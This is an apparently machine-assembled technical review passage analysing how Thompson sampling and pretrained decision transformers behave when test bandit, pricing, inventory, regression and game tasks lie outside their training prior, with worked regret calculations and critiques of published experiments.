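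### Where the posterior ends up

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* describes the pretrained model's implicit posterior as concentrating on the true test environment as the history grows. This can't happen if the prior puts no probability on or near that environment, because the posterior must then put all its weight on wrong environments.

To see which ones, let $g$ be the true density of the rewards and $f_\theta$ the density that environment $\theta$ predicts. Each reward $r$ adds $\log f_\theta(r) - \log f_{\theta'}(r)$ to the log-odds of $\theta$ against $\theta'$. On average this equals

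$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f_{\theta'}) - \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f) = \int g \log \frac{g}{f}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $f$ predicts data from $g$. The log-odds in favour of the environment with the smaller divergence therefore grow in proportion to the number of rewards, and the prior odds stop mattering. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a heuristic argument of this kind. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a fixed set of environments. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to much richer priors and gives the rate of concentration.

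For Gaussian rewards with known noise, the divergence is $(\mu - \theta)^2 / (2\sigma^2)$, so the average in the support with the smallest divergence is the one nearest the true average. If an arm in the running example averages 1.4, the posterior for its average concentrates at 1. Each pull multiplies the odds of 1 over 0.9 by about 1.65, so ten pulls multiply them by about 150.

Berk also found that the set can contain several environments and that the posterior need not converge to any one of them. For example, if a prior allows an arm's mean reward to be only 0.5 or 0.8 and the true mean is 0.65, both values fit equally well. The log-odds between them then wander without drift, and the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one value to near-certainty in the other.

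### The policy's own choices affect which environment fits best

Berk's result concerns data that arrive regardless of what the learner believes. A bandit policy chooses its data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) therefore weights the divergence by how often the learner takes each action. In a bandit with average rewards $\mu_a$ and pull frequencies $w_a$, the posterior moves towards the environments that minimise

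$$\sum_a w_a \frac{(\mu_a - \theta_a)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The frequencies and the posterior depend on each other. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the points where this process can settle as pairs of actions and beliefs in which the actions are optimal given the belief, and the belief is the best fit to the data those actions generate.

Thompson sampling doesn't always reach such a resting point. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify every possible outcome with two arms, two candidate environments and Gaussian rewards. Their classification applies to the earlier two-environment bandit because Thompson sampling never pulls the other three arms. In environment A, arm 1 averages 0.8 and arm 2 averages 0.5, and environment B swaps these values. On average, a pull of arm 1 favours A if arm 1's true average is above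 the midpoint, 0.65, and a pull of arm 2 favours B if arm 2's true average is above 0.65.

| True averages of arms 1 and 2 | Arm 1 favours | Arm 2 favours | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | A | A | Settles on A and pulls arm 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | A | B | Settles on A or B, depending on early luck |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | B | A | Never settles |

Dai and colleagues call the second case self-confirming. The arm recommended under each environment yields rewards that support that environment, so a run that settles on B loses 0.2 per round forever. The third case is self-defeating, because the arm recommended under each environment yields evidence against that environment. A pull of arm 1 moves the log-odds towards B by 0.17 on average, and a pull of arm 2 moves them towards A by 0.83. These shifts balance if the policy pulls arm 1 five times as often as arm 2, for an average loss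 of 0.2/6, or about 0.03, per round. Regret is linear here too, though much smaller.

Dai and colleagues expect that with more candidate environments, the posterior will concentrate on one environment or a small subset, because the conditions for permanent mixing over all of them become harder to meet.

### Two arms above or below the prior's range

The policy behaves differently under a continuous prior like the one in the running example. The calculation here is a large-sample approximation, not a published result. It assumes exact Thompson sampling on two arms with independent uniform priors between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$. The arms' true averages are 1.3 and 1.6.

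1. After $n_i$ pulls, the posterior for arm $i$ is a bell curve around its observed average, cut off at 0 and 1. The observed average is close to the true one, $1 + d_i$, with $d_1 = 0.3$ and $d_2 = 0.6$.
2. Write a posterior draw as $1 - x_i$. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-n_i (d_i + x_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. For large $n_i$ the draws are so close to 1 that the $x_i^2$ term is negligible, which leaves an exponential distribution with rate $n_i d_i / \sigma^2$.
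3. Thompson sampling pulls the arm with the smaller $x_i$. For two exponential variables, the probability that the first is smaller is its share of the total rate, so
$$\Pr(\text{arm 1}) = \frac{d_1 n_1}{d_1 n_1 + d_2 n_2}.$$
4. On average, then, $dn_1/dn_2 = d_1 n_1 / (d_2 n_2)$, which gives $n_1 = c\, n_2^{\,d_1/d_2}$ for some constant $c$.

Here $d_1/d_2 = 1/2$, so the number of pulls of the worse arm grows like $\sqrt{T}$ in each run, whereas inside the support it would grow only like $\log T$. Both arms' posteriors concentrate at 1, but the better arm's posterior does so faster per pull, so the policy still pulls that arm more often.

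The constant $c$ depends on chance in the early rounds and can be very large. If the policy pulls the worse arm first, the other arm's posterior is still uniform, and Thompson sampling pulls that arm only when a uniform draw exceeds a draw that is close to 1. After $n$ pulls of the worse arm, this happens with probability about $0.3/n$ per round. In roughly one in six of these runs, or 8% of all runs, the policy never pulls the better arm in 500 rounds and incurs a regret of 150. The share of such runs shrinks only like $T^{-0.3}$, so they alone contribute regret of order $T^{0.7}$ to the average over runs.

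Now lower both averages to −0.6 and −0.3. The gap and the noise are the same as before, but the posteriors pile up at 0. Let $d_1 = 0.6$ and $d_2 = 0.3$ be the distances below 0. The draws are again exponential with rates $n_i d_i/\sigma^2$, but Thompson sampling now pulls the arm whose draw lies *farther* from the edge:

$$\Pr(\text{arm 1}) = \frac{d_2 n_2}{d_1 n_1 + d_2 n_2}.$$

The more often the policy pulls an arm, the closer its posterior moves to 0 and the less attractive it becomes. The long-run share $s$ of the worse arm must equal its own probability,

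$$s = \frac{d_2 (1-s)}{d_1 s + d_2 (1-s)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{s}{1-s} = \sqrt{\frac{d_2}{d_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}},$$

so $s \approx 0.41$. The policy pulls the worse arm in 41% of rounds however long it runs, and it loses about 0.12 per round. Over 500 rounds this is 62, compared with 75 for random play.

| True averages | Posteriors pile up at | Pulls of the worse arm |
|---|---|---|
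| 0.3 and 0.6 | The true values | Order $\log T$ |
| 1.3 and 1.6 | 1 and 1 | Order $\sqrt{T}$ in each run, with a widely varying constant |
| −0.6 and −0.3 | 0 and 0 | 41% of rounds |

Thompson sampling with a suitable prior would have the same regret in all three rows. The table also describes an ideal DPT trained on averages between 0 and 1.

The policy learns less as the test environment moves farther from the support. At −10.3 and −10, it pulls the worse arm 49.6% of the time. At 11 and 11.3, the number of worse-arm pulls grows almost in proportion to time (exponent 0.97).

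Many environments outside the support are harmless, however. The posterior moves each arm's average to the nearest allowed value, which causes trouble only if it creates a tie for the best arm. If four arms average between 0 and 0.9 and the fifth averages 1.4, the policy misestimates the fifth arm's average but still correctly chooses that arm.

### When the prior probability is small but not zero

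Giving the true environment a small positive prior probability instead of zero makes a difference only if the policy has enough time to learn from its observations. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) studies a two-armed problem in which the true environment has prior probability $p$. In theory and in simulations of 10,000 rounds, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{1/p}$ when $p$ is small, so making the true environment 100 times less probable under the prior multiplies regret by ten.

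Over a limited number of rounds, a tiny prior probability can have nearly the same effect as zero. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe arms that succeed half the time and risky arms that may succeed three quarters of the time. The wrong prior gives each risky arm only a $1/T^2$ chance of being that good, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The chance that Thompson sampling ever tries a risky arm is then of order $1/T$, so when a good risky arm exists, it almost always loses 0.25 in expected reward per round.

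### A wrong noise level does less damage

If only the noise level lies outside the support, the closest environment in the support still has the correct average rewards, because for Gaussian rewards the divergence is smallest at the true average whatever noise level the prior assumes. The policy can therefore still identify the best arm, and only the width of the posterior is wrong.

Suppose the prior sets the standard deviation of the noise at 0.3, but the true value is 0.6. The two arms average 0.5 and 0.8, and the policy already has an accurate estimate of the first average. Four pulls of the better arm happened to average only 0.2. With the correct noise level, Thompson sampling would try that arm again with probability 21%, or about once in five rounds, but with the prior's noise level the probability drops to 2.5%, or about once in 40. The policy loses reward during the delay, but it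 eventually tries the arm again, and each new pull then tends to correct the estimate. If the prior sets the noise too high, the policy explores for longer than it needs to. Experiments that change the noise level therefore test a milder failure than the one that occurs when averages fall below the range.

### Do trained networks follow the posterior?

All this describes exact inference. A trained network could do something entirely different on histories from environments outside the support, because they are so rare in training that errors on them barely affect the loss.

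Chen and colleagues tested two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet. One of their three test problems is the running example, with the same prior, noise, horizon and network size. The others are a bandit with win-or-lose rewards and a linear bandit with ten arms. They drew all test environments from the training prior.

The first condition concerns which features of the history matter. In these bandits, the posterior depends only on each arm's number of pulls and total reward. Chen and colleagues changed histories without changing these numbers, either by sorting the rounds by reward or, except in the win-or-lose bandit, by replacing each arm's rewards with their average plus artificial noise that sums to zero. These changes would not affect a posterior sampler's output probabilities. In tests on 5,000 environments each, DPT's probabilities shifted systematically at every history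 length tested. The largest p-value was about 0.0002, and many were below $10^{-300}$.

These p-values show that the shift is real but not that it is large, since a very small average difference can be detected with 5,000 pairs. The altered histories are also unusual, because rewards almost never arrive in ascending order and the artificial noise has a standard deviation of about 0.58, nearly twice that of the training noise. A network that treated the noise level as unknown would respond to the wider spread and could still be Bayesian, with a different prior. Chen and colleagues therefore make their conclusion about DPT conditional on the standard reward model.

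Sensitivity to order is not the main cause. Chen and colleagues gave their network each round's position in the history. When they removed this information and made the network's output independent of order, the network passed the sorting test by construction but still failed the test with replaced rewards.

The other condition is the martingale property. A Bayesian who expects to be more confident in arm 1 tomorrow should already be more confident today. So if a model simulates future rounds, its average probability for each arm after those rounds must equal its current probability. DPT can't generate rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the optimal arm and that arm's reward. GDPT predicts the next arm and reward in Thompson sampling histories. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT passed only two, both in the win-or-lose bandit.

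The result for DPT′ is weaker evidence than GDPT's failures, because even an ideal DPT′ could fail. Suppose arm 1 averages 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability and arm 2 always averages 0.5. Half the time, an ideal DPT′ generates a pull of arm 1 as the optimal arm, with a reward near 0.8. The rest of the time it generates a pull of arm 2. It never generates a pull of arm 1 with a low reward, so its average probability for arm 1 rises from 50% to about 64% after one generated round. GDPT doesn't have this flaw, since its training histories include pulls with low rewards, although each test started from a single fixed history.

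GDPT's regret in the Gaussian bandit nevertheless closely followed Thompson sampling's, so good decisions inside the prior are weak evidence of what a network would do outside it.

### How much small deviations matter

A network that is almost a posterior sampler could still behave very differently from an exact one. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) constructs an approximation that assigns zero probability to every environment in which a certain arm is best. If the posterior gives those environments little probability, the approximation is very close to it by a standard measure. But the policy never pulls that arm, so if that arm is the best one, regret grows linearly.

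In *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a network trained to produce posterior samples had slightly higher regret than exact Thompson sampling under the same Gaussian process prior, a distribution over smooth functions. The paper attributes such gaps to runs that collect data whose posterior the network hasn't fully learned. Environments outside the support should produce such data much more often.

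The decision rule also depends on the training objective. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prove that transformers can approximate a broad class of interactive algorithms, including Thompson sampling. When they trained models on rewards rather than optimal actions, different rewards led to different decision rules. So the architecture alone doesn't make a network a posterior sampler.

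To identify the rule a network has learned, Wu and colleagues compare the network with several candidate algorithms on histories where the candidates disagree. The two arms at −0.6 and −0.3 would make a good test, because an exact posterior sampler with the training prior pulls the worse arm 41% of the time, while a rule that favours the higher observed average would soon almost stop pulling it.

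### When regression models go beyond their prior

The clearest evidence that networks can usefully depart from their prior comes from regression. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict $y = w \cdot x$ from up to 50 example pairs. Each task is a ten-dimensional unit vector $w$. They drew the training vectors from a cone around a fixed axis and varied the cone's half-angle, the largest angle between $w$ and the axis, from 15° to 180°. They tested each model on vectors at all angles.

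Models trained on narrow cones did well inside the cone and worse outside it. When the training cone's half-angle was about 120° or more, the error was low and nearly the same in every direction, including the one opposite the cone's axis. With noisy outputs, this required a half-angle of at least about 135°.

Exact Bayesian inference can't do this, because the posterior concentrates on the allowed vector nearest to the truth. For a cone of 120° and a test vector 175° or more from the axis, the nearest allowed vector is at least 55° away, so the squared error is between 0.85 and 1, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Without noise, such examples are impossible under the prior and Bayes' rule gives no answer, so the comparison uses the nearest vector as the limit for small noise. Models trained on cones of 45° or more already did better than this nearest-vector rule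 on distant tasks.

One reason may be that the general solution and the Bayesian one have almost the same training loss. Without noise, ordinary least squares recovers any $w$ exactly from ten examples, whether it lies inside or outside the cone. Exact Bayesian inference improves on least squares mainly in the first few examples, and only if the cone is narrow. Consistent with this, Goddard and colleagues found that models trained on narrow cones had lower error than least squares on short histories inside the cone, while models trained on cones above the threshold performed similarly to least squares.

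The result is less surprising than "outside the support" suggests. A cone with a half-angle of 120° contains about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions. It also contains $-w$ for every excluded vector $w$, so a network that had learned to flip its prediction when all the example outputs change sign could handle the excluded vectors too. But the share of directions in the cone can't fully explain the result, because the threshold was still about 120° in three dimensions, where the cone contains only 75% of directions. The threshold was also the same for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

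### The number of training tasks

The idea of a threshold goes back to Raventós and colleagues (2023), who varied the number of training tasks instead of their spread. If a network trains on a finite list of regression tasks, exact inference with that list as the prior can only return mixtures of the listed tasks. The networks behaved this way when the number of tasks was below a threshold, but above it they generalised beyond the list and performed like ridge regression, the Bayesian answer for the full distribution from which the list came. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that this transition persists when the training tasks have more structure, and that it doesn't depend on the test distribution.

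In the dark room environment, a network reached goals that never occurred in training. To do this, it probably needs to train on enough goals to learn the population they were drawn from, instead of memorizing the training goals.

Goddard and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and the width of the cone they were drawn from across 480 models. Models trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on many tasks from a narrow cone generalised only within that cone. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cone predicted well in all directions. The benefits of diversity also depend on how the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed on test vectors orthogonal to all training vectors.

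Decision problems lack an equally clean test. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that performance outside the training distribution improves with larger models, longer pretraining and more diverse experience, but it does not identify a threshold. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) controls the amount and type of diversity across shifts, but its agents keep learning as the tasks change, so it does not test policies with frozen weights.

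The regression results may not carry over to bandits, because a bandit policy with a slightly wrong rule may stop collecting the data that would correct it. To test this, one could train policies on mean rewards drawn from progressively wider ranges, then test each policy on mean rewards a fixed distance outside its range. The regret would show at what width, if any, the policy stops acting as if mean rewards could not fall outside the training range.

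### A general method inside the network

In theory, a network may also work outside the support of its prior because it has learned an algorithm that works for every environment. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* studies this possibility for policy evaluation, which means predicting the total future reward from each state under a fixed policy, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

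Temporal-difference learning is a standard method for this problem. It compares the current estimate for a state with the reward that follows plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next state, and adjusts the estimate by the difference. The paper describes weights for which each layer of a simplified transformer performs one such update. If the input lists every state's reward and transition probabilities, layer $l$ computes

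$$v_{l+1} = r + \gamma P v_l,$$

where $v_l$ is the vector of estimates, $r$ the vector of rewards and $P$ the matrix of transition probabilities. Each layer multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 30 layers, at most about 4% of the largest true value remains.

This formula does not depend on the training distribution. If all rewards are ten times as large as any in training, the estimates are also ten times as large, with the same relative accuracy. An exact posterior in the bandit example would instead have put the estimates at the edge of its range.

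The paper proves that, as the number of layers goes to infinity, these weights become a global minimiser of its pretraining loss. This loss is the size of the average training update, so a value of zero means that the average update doesn't change the weights. The proof doesn't show that training reaches these weights, or that no other minimiser exists. But in experiments with 30 layers and 20,000 training tasks, the average weights over 20 runs came close to the predicted pattern. This happened even when the training target was the observed total reward instead of a temporal-difference estimate, so the network wasn't merely reproducing its training algorithm.

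The result has a narrow scope. The transformer uses linear attention, which omits the usual softmax, and the proof restricts which weights can be nonzero. The network only predicts values and does not choose actions or explore. In the proof, it also receives the exact rewards and transition probabilities, so there is no uncertainty for a prior to reduce. The experiments do use sampled histories at test time, and errors fell as the histories grew longer, but the test tasks came from the training distribution.

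## What do experiments on bandits, pricing and inventory show outside the prior?

In theory, an exact posterior sampler can fail badly when average rewards fall below its prior's range, but a wrong noise level alone does much less harm. Five tests on trained networks change the noise or make a milder change. The two papers describing these tests report that the pretrained network roughly matched its best competitors in the bandit tests and beat every competitor in pricing and inventory.

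| Paper | Problem | Training | Test | Relation to the training prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Bandit | Noise standard deviation 0.3 | 0, 0.3 and 0.5 | Outside the support, except at 0.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Bandit | Gaussian rewards | Win-or-lose rewards | Outside the support |
| Wang and colleagues | Pricing | Noise variance 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | Outside the support, except at 0.2 |
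| Wang and colleagues | Pricing and inventory | Half linear, half squared demand | One type alone | Inside the support, density ratio 2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Inventory | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | Same prior, longer run |

### Bandits with more noise or none

Lee and colleagues tested the network from the running example on 200 new bandits at each noise level, for 500 rounds each. They compared it with an upper-confidence-bound rule, Thompson sampling and a greedy rule that tries each arm once and then follows the highest observed average. They conclude that the network is about as robust to the change in noise as Thompson sampling, both online and with fixed histories. Their chart of online regret only goes up to about 30, while random play has a regret of about 167, so no method failed outright.

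At zero noise, the greedy rule is hard to beat because it has every arm's exact average after five rounds. Its total regret in a typical bandit is only 1.67. An exact posterior sampler trained at a noise level of 0.3 would keep treating each reward as noisy. With two arms whose averages are 0.5 and 0.8, this sampler still picks the worse arm with probability 29% after one pull of each. By a rough calculation, it pulls that arm seven or eight times in 500 rounds, for a regret of about 2.3, although a single pull, with a regret of 0.3, would have been enough.

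The upper-confidence-bound rule has the same problem. Lee and colleagues set its exploration bonus to $\sqrt{1/n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$. This bonus doesn't shrink when the noise disappears, so the rule pulls the worse of the two arms nine times. A network that always acted as if the training noise were present could therefore match this baseline and still have seven or eight times the necessary regret.

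Thompson sampling is a more informative baseline because Lee and colleagues gave it the correct noise variance and nearly the right prior for the averages. However, the paper's description leaves unclear whether they updated the variance at each test noise level. If they did, Thompson sampling comes close to a policy with the test prior, and the network's similar regret suggests that the wrong noise level raised its regret only slightly. If they left the standard deviation at 0.3, Thompson sampling had the same wrong assumption as the network. Both would then give each reward 2.8 times the correct weight at a noise level of 0.5, and similar regret would not show whether this mattered.

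### Win-or-lose rewards

In their second test, Lee and colleagues replaced the Gaussian rewards with rewards of 0 or 1. None of the training histories had binary rewards, but the paper reports strong performance both online and with fixed histories.

The change from Gaussian to Bernoulli rewards is smaller than it looks. An arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise has mean $\mu$, which always lies in the training range of 0 to 1. The standard deviation of its rewards is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 0.3 for an arm with mean 0.9 and at most 0.5 for any arm, so the spread for good arms is close to the one in training. A posterior that assumes Gaussian noise still converges to the true means, because a Gaussian model fits best at the observed average whatever the distribution of the rewards.

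The wrong reward family can still slow learning after bad luck. Suppose one arm is known to average 0.8, and another, which really averages 0.9, gives a reward of 0 on its first pull. With the correct win-or-lose model and a uniform prior, the probability that the second arm averages more than 0.8 is then 4%, so Thompson sampling waits about 25 rounds on average before trying it again. With the Gaussian model and a noise level of 0.3, the probability is 0.8% and the average wait is about 130 rounds. The extra delay reduces total reward by roughly 10, but the first pull gives 0 only one time in ten, so the delay adds only about 1 to average regret. A network that followed the wrong model exactly could therefore still do well on average in this test.

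The Thompson sampling baseline also assumes Gaussian rewards, so it doesn't show how well a model trained on win-or-lose bandits would perform. Thompson sampling with the exact posterior for win-or-lose rewards would be a better reference and needs no training, but Lee and colleagues did not include it. If the arms' average rewards are drawn uniformly, each arm's posterior depends only on its numbers of wins and losses, and the method takes a few lines of code.

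### One test with a retrained model

Lee and colleagues tested a history shift using fixed histories with extra pulls of the best arm. They also trained a second network for these test conditions, with the same number of training samples and epochs as the first.

The standard network again matched Thompson sampling, but the retrained one did better than both, which suggests that the mismatch still hurt the standard network's performance.

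The source of the loss is clearest in the extreme case, where the history contains only pulls of the best arm. Under the standard training distribution, an arm's share of the pulls carries no information about its quality. If the arm in the history averages $m$, it beats all four untried arms with probability $m^4$, and each untried arm is the best with probability $(1-m^4)/4$. The ideal standard network therefore stays with the arm in the history only if $m^4$ exceeds 0.2, which requires $m$ above 0.67. The best of five uniform averages is below this in 13% of bandits, and the network then switches to a worse arm. Its average loss per decision is about 0.037. For the ideal retrained network, a long history with a single arm is strong evidence that this arm is the best, so it loses almost nothing.

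The noise and reward-family tests have no retrained network for comparison, and a cost of this size could exist there too.

### Pricing with different noise

Wang and colleagues trained their pricing network at a noise variance of 0.2. The network had lower regret than every baseline at test variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and they report no "significant sign of failure" outside the training distribution.

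The pricing test is milder than the bandit test because the noise changes less. Assuming the wrong noise also affects the ideal pricing network in fewer ways. Because the network outputs a single price, the assumed noise changes only how much weight it gives the data relative to the prior, whereas a bandit network that samples its actions also explores too much or too little.

A simple example shows how little this can matter. Suppose a policy has to estimate one unknown number with a Gaussian prior of variance 1, from one observation with noise variance $v$. If it assumes a noise variance of $v_0$, it gives the observation a weight of $w = 1/(1+v_0)$, and its expected squared error is

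$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 v.$$

| True noise variance | Error with the correct variance | Error when assuming 0.2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.231 | 0.236 | 2% |

When the noise variance rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the error of the policy that assumes 0.2 rises by 0.069. About 92% of this increase would occur even if the policy assumed the correct variance, because more noise makes the problem harder. With ten observations, the wrong assumption adds 0.3% to the error at a variance of 0.3.

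Optimal prices depend on demand coefficients in a more complicated way than in this example, but the example suggests that the test is hard to fail, because a network that relied completely on the training noise would do almost as well as one that inferred the true noise from its history. The result is reassuring for small changes in noise but is weak evidence about larger shifts.

The written result is also ambiguous at one point. Wang and colleagues say that, outside the training distribution, regret was lower at a variance of 0.2 and higher at 0.3. But 0.2 is the training value, so they may have meant 0.1, which would fit their explanation that more noise makes the problem harder for every algorithm. If regret really was lower at 0.2 than at 0.1, difficulty can't explain it, since the problem is easier at 0.1. The network would then have handled the lower noise worse than the simple calculation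 predicts, which would suggest that it had trouble with the shift.

### Demand of one type

Wang and colleagues trained additional pricing and inventory networks on an even mixture of linear and squared demand functions, with six market features for pricing and four for inventory. They tested each network on the mixture, squared demand alone and linear demand alone, with 100 runs per test. The baselines all assume linear demand. The networks had lower regret than every baseline in all three tests, and their lead was clearest when demand could be squared.

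The density ratio is 2, so this is a mild shift for the network. Its expected regret on the mixture is the average of its regrets on the two types, so the mixture test adds no information about the network beyond the other two results.

The network also has little to learn about the demand type. By the earlier argument about Bayesian prediction, starting with a 50% probability on the correct type adds at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to an exact forecaster's total log loss. The corresponding bound for learning the five averages in the five-armed bandit was about 26. These bounds apply to forecasts, not prices, but they suggest finding the demand type is the easier part of the problem. In a smaller experiment with eight linear and eight squared environments, the trained network's actions stayed close to those of the exact posterior rule.

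Only the baselines have a misspecified model in this experiment, although Wang and colleagues present the network as a solution to model misspecification. The result supports the advice to train on every demand type that might occur, since one network can then handle several types, unlike a linear method. It doesn't show how the network performs on a type left out of training.

To test performance outside the prior, researchers could train a network on linear demand alone and test it on squared demand. The network would then face the same mismatch as the baselines, which fit a linear model to nonlinear demand. It might adapt better than they did, but the existing experiment gives no reason to expect that. The baselines' larger deficit under squared demand is also hard to interpret, because squared demand may change the size of revenues, which would increase regret for every method.

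The reverse comparison, on linear demand, may need no new training. Wang and colleagues' main pricing and inventory experiments appear to use linear demand with the same numbers of features. If so, the networks from those experiments already have the correct prior for the linear test. Subtracting their regret from that of the mixture-trained networks would directly measure how much regret the wrong prior adds, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

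### Inventory decisions over 200 rounds

To test a longer horizon, Wang and colleagues trained inventory networks on 100 rounds and ran them for 200, with a context window that keeps only the most recent rounds. They report that stock levels stayed nearly optimal after round 100 and that total regret at round 200 was lower than the baselines'.

A second version of the test used censored demand, where the seller observes sales but not the customers who leave empty-handed. This is harder because the seller must sometimes stock more than usual to find out how high demand can go. A sliding window eventually drops these early experiments from the input. If the window is as long as the training runs, every training history started at round 1, but the input at test round 150 starts mid-run, after the policy has settled. The network's good result under these conditions is therefore some evidence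 that it is robust to history shift.

Total regret is a less informative comparison, because at round 200 it includes the lead that the network built up over the first 100 rounds, when nothing was unusual. The window also stops the network from improving, because it limits the network to a fixed number of observations at a time, while the baselines can use all of them.

Suppose a baseline's loss per round falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is typical when cost is smooth around the best stock level, and the network's loss per round is half the baseline's at round 100 and stays at that level. The baseline would then match the network at round 200, when the test ends, and do better from then on. Runs of 1,000 rounds would show whether this happens. However, it would reflect a limit of the context window and would not be evidence about the effect of a wrong prior.

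### Average rewards stay in the training range

None of the five tests moves the average rewards outside the training range or adds a structure missing from training, the changes for which theory predicts serious failures. In the earlier example with two arms below the prior's range, for instance, an exact posterior sampler never stops pulling the worse arm.

In their discussion, Lee and colleagues describe their analysis of new tasks as preliminary but promising, and suggest that more diverse training tasks could improve generalisation. They make a stronger claim in the introduction, where they call the learned strategies "robust and generalizable". The bandit evidence supports this claim for moderate changes in noise and for win-or-lose rewards.

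A test with shifted averages would need no further training, because the frozen network can also serve as the retrained one. If a researcher subtracts 1 from every reward in the five-armed bandit, all averages lie between −1 and 0. An ideal network trained on these lower rewards would act exactly like the original ideal network with 1 added back to each reward. The researcher could therefore run the existing network twice in the same bandits, once with the lowered rewards as input and once with 1 added back. The difference in regret would estimate how much regret the wrong prior adds.

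## What happens in control tasks, games and language-model agents?

In the bandit, pricing and inventory problems, a formula generates the training environments, so researchers can check whether a test environment lies inside the support. In control tasks and games, the training environments usually form a finite list, so strictly, any task not on the list lies outside the support. The density ratio is infinite both for a new goal in a familiar room and for an entirely different game, so researchers can't use it to tell which test is harsher and have to describe what changed instead. For language models, they don't know the list of training environments either.

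### New goals in a familiar room

In the dark room of Lee and colleagues, which reserves 20 of its 100 goals for testing, the test tasks differ only mildly from the training tasks. The room, the moves and the reward rule stay the same, and most of what works for a training goal also works for the goal next to it. Two adjacent goals share at least one optimal move from 98 of the 100 squares and conflict only on the two goal squares. If Lee and colleagues picked the held-out goals at random, there is only about a one in 1,000 chance that all four neighbours of a held-out interior goal are also missing from training.

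The history also makes the task easy to identify, because a single reward reveals the goal. When the history contained a step onto the goal, the network took a direct path there. With an expert's history it was nearly optimal. With random histories, which had an average total reward of 1.1, its average return was 61.5, which may be close to the best possible. An episode lasts 100 steps and no goal is more than 18 moves away, so a policy that goes straight to the goal collects more than 80. But if rewards occur independently in random data, about a third of the histories contain none, and no policy can locate the goal from them. Returns of about 90 on the other two thirds would give an average of about 60.

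Starting online with an empty history, the network solved the held-out goals faster than algorithm distillation and reached a higher final return than RL². PPO, which started from scratch, made no significant progress in 40 episodes. This shows that pretraining helps on held-out goals. Measuring how much return the network lost because those goals were missing from its training would require a second network trained on all 100 goals.

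Lee and colleagues also built a version with three possible tasks and trained on expert demonstrations of only two. At test time, the network received demonstrations of those two tasks and combined parts of them into an optimal path to the third goal. A posterior sampler with only two goals in its prior could not have selected the third. The paper shows only one such path, so it is unclear how often this works.

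In other papers, "unseen" tasks differ even less from the training tasks. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, report that their models generalise to unseen problems, but their formal set-up draws each test task from the same distribution as the training tasks. They contribute a way to train without optimal labels, by giving more weight to recorded actions that did better than the recorded policy's average. In many of their tests, the resulting model performs about as well as DPT, but these tests use a correct prior.

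### New games, with an expert's help

MiniHack is a collection of dungeon puzzles, and Procgen is a set of 16 arcade-style games with images as input. Both generate a new layout, or level, from each random seed. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 12 tasks from each collection and tested them on four others. For example, in one Procgen training game a fish eats smaller fish, and in one test game a ninja jumps across ledges. In an earlier preprint of the same work, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) specify that the training and test tasks share actions but differ in their states, transitions and rewards.

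A game outside the network's prior is a much larger change than a new goal square, but the network also gets more help. Before it acts, it receives one to seven expert demonstrations of the same level, so it doesn't have to explore or infer the task from rewards. Success therefore shows that a network can imitate an expert in such a game, which is easier than finding a good policy without demonstrations.

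The structure of the training data strongly affected performance on new tasks. Raparthy and colleagues trained two networks on 100,000 levels of the same MiniHack task, then gave each network one demonstration of a different task, a labyrinth. The network trained on single episodes had an average return of −0.32, while the one trained on sequences of several episodes reached 0.78. If no training input contains two episodes of the same level, training does little to teach a network to use an earlier episode. Consistent with this, results on new tasks improved as the share of training sequences with at least two episodes from the same level rose from 0% to 100%.

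Randomness in the training games seemed to help too. In some training levels, the game ignored the chosen action with probability 0.1 and repeated the previous one. Raparthy and colleagues trained one network with this randomness and one without it, then tested each network with and without the randomness.

| Training levels | Return on a new task without randomness | Return on a new task with randomness |
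|---|---|---|
| With randomness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Without randomness | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In this crossed design, difficulty can't explain the gaps within a column. In the first column, the network trained under conditions that didn't match the test did better than the one trained under matching conditions. Raparthy and colleagues suggest that without randomness, the demonstration and the episode to be predicted are often identical, so the network learns only to copy. The evidence is thin, because each network was trained only three times and the standard deviations are as large as 0.17, while the gaps are 0.14.

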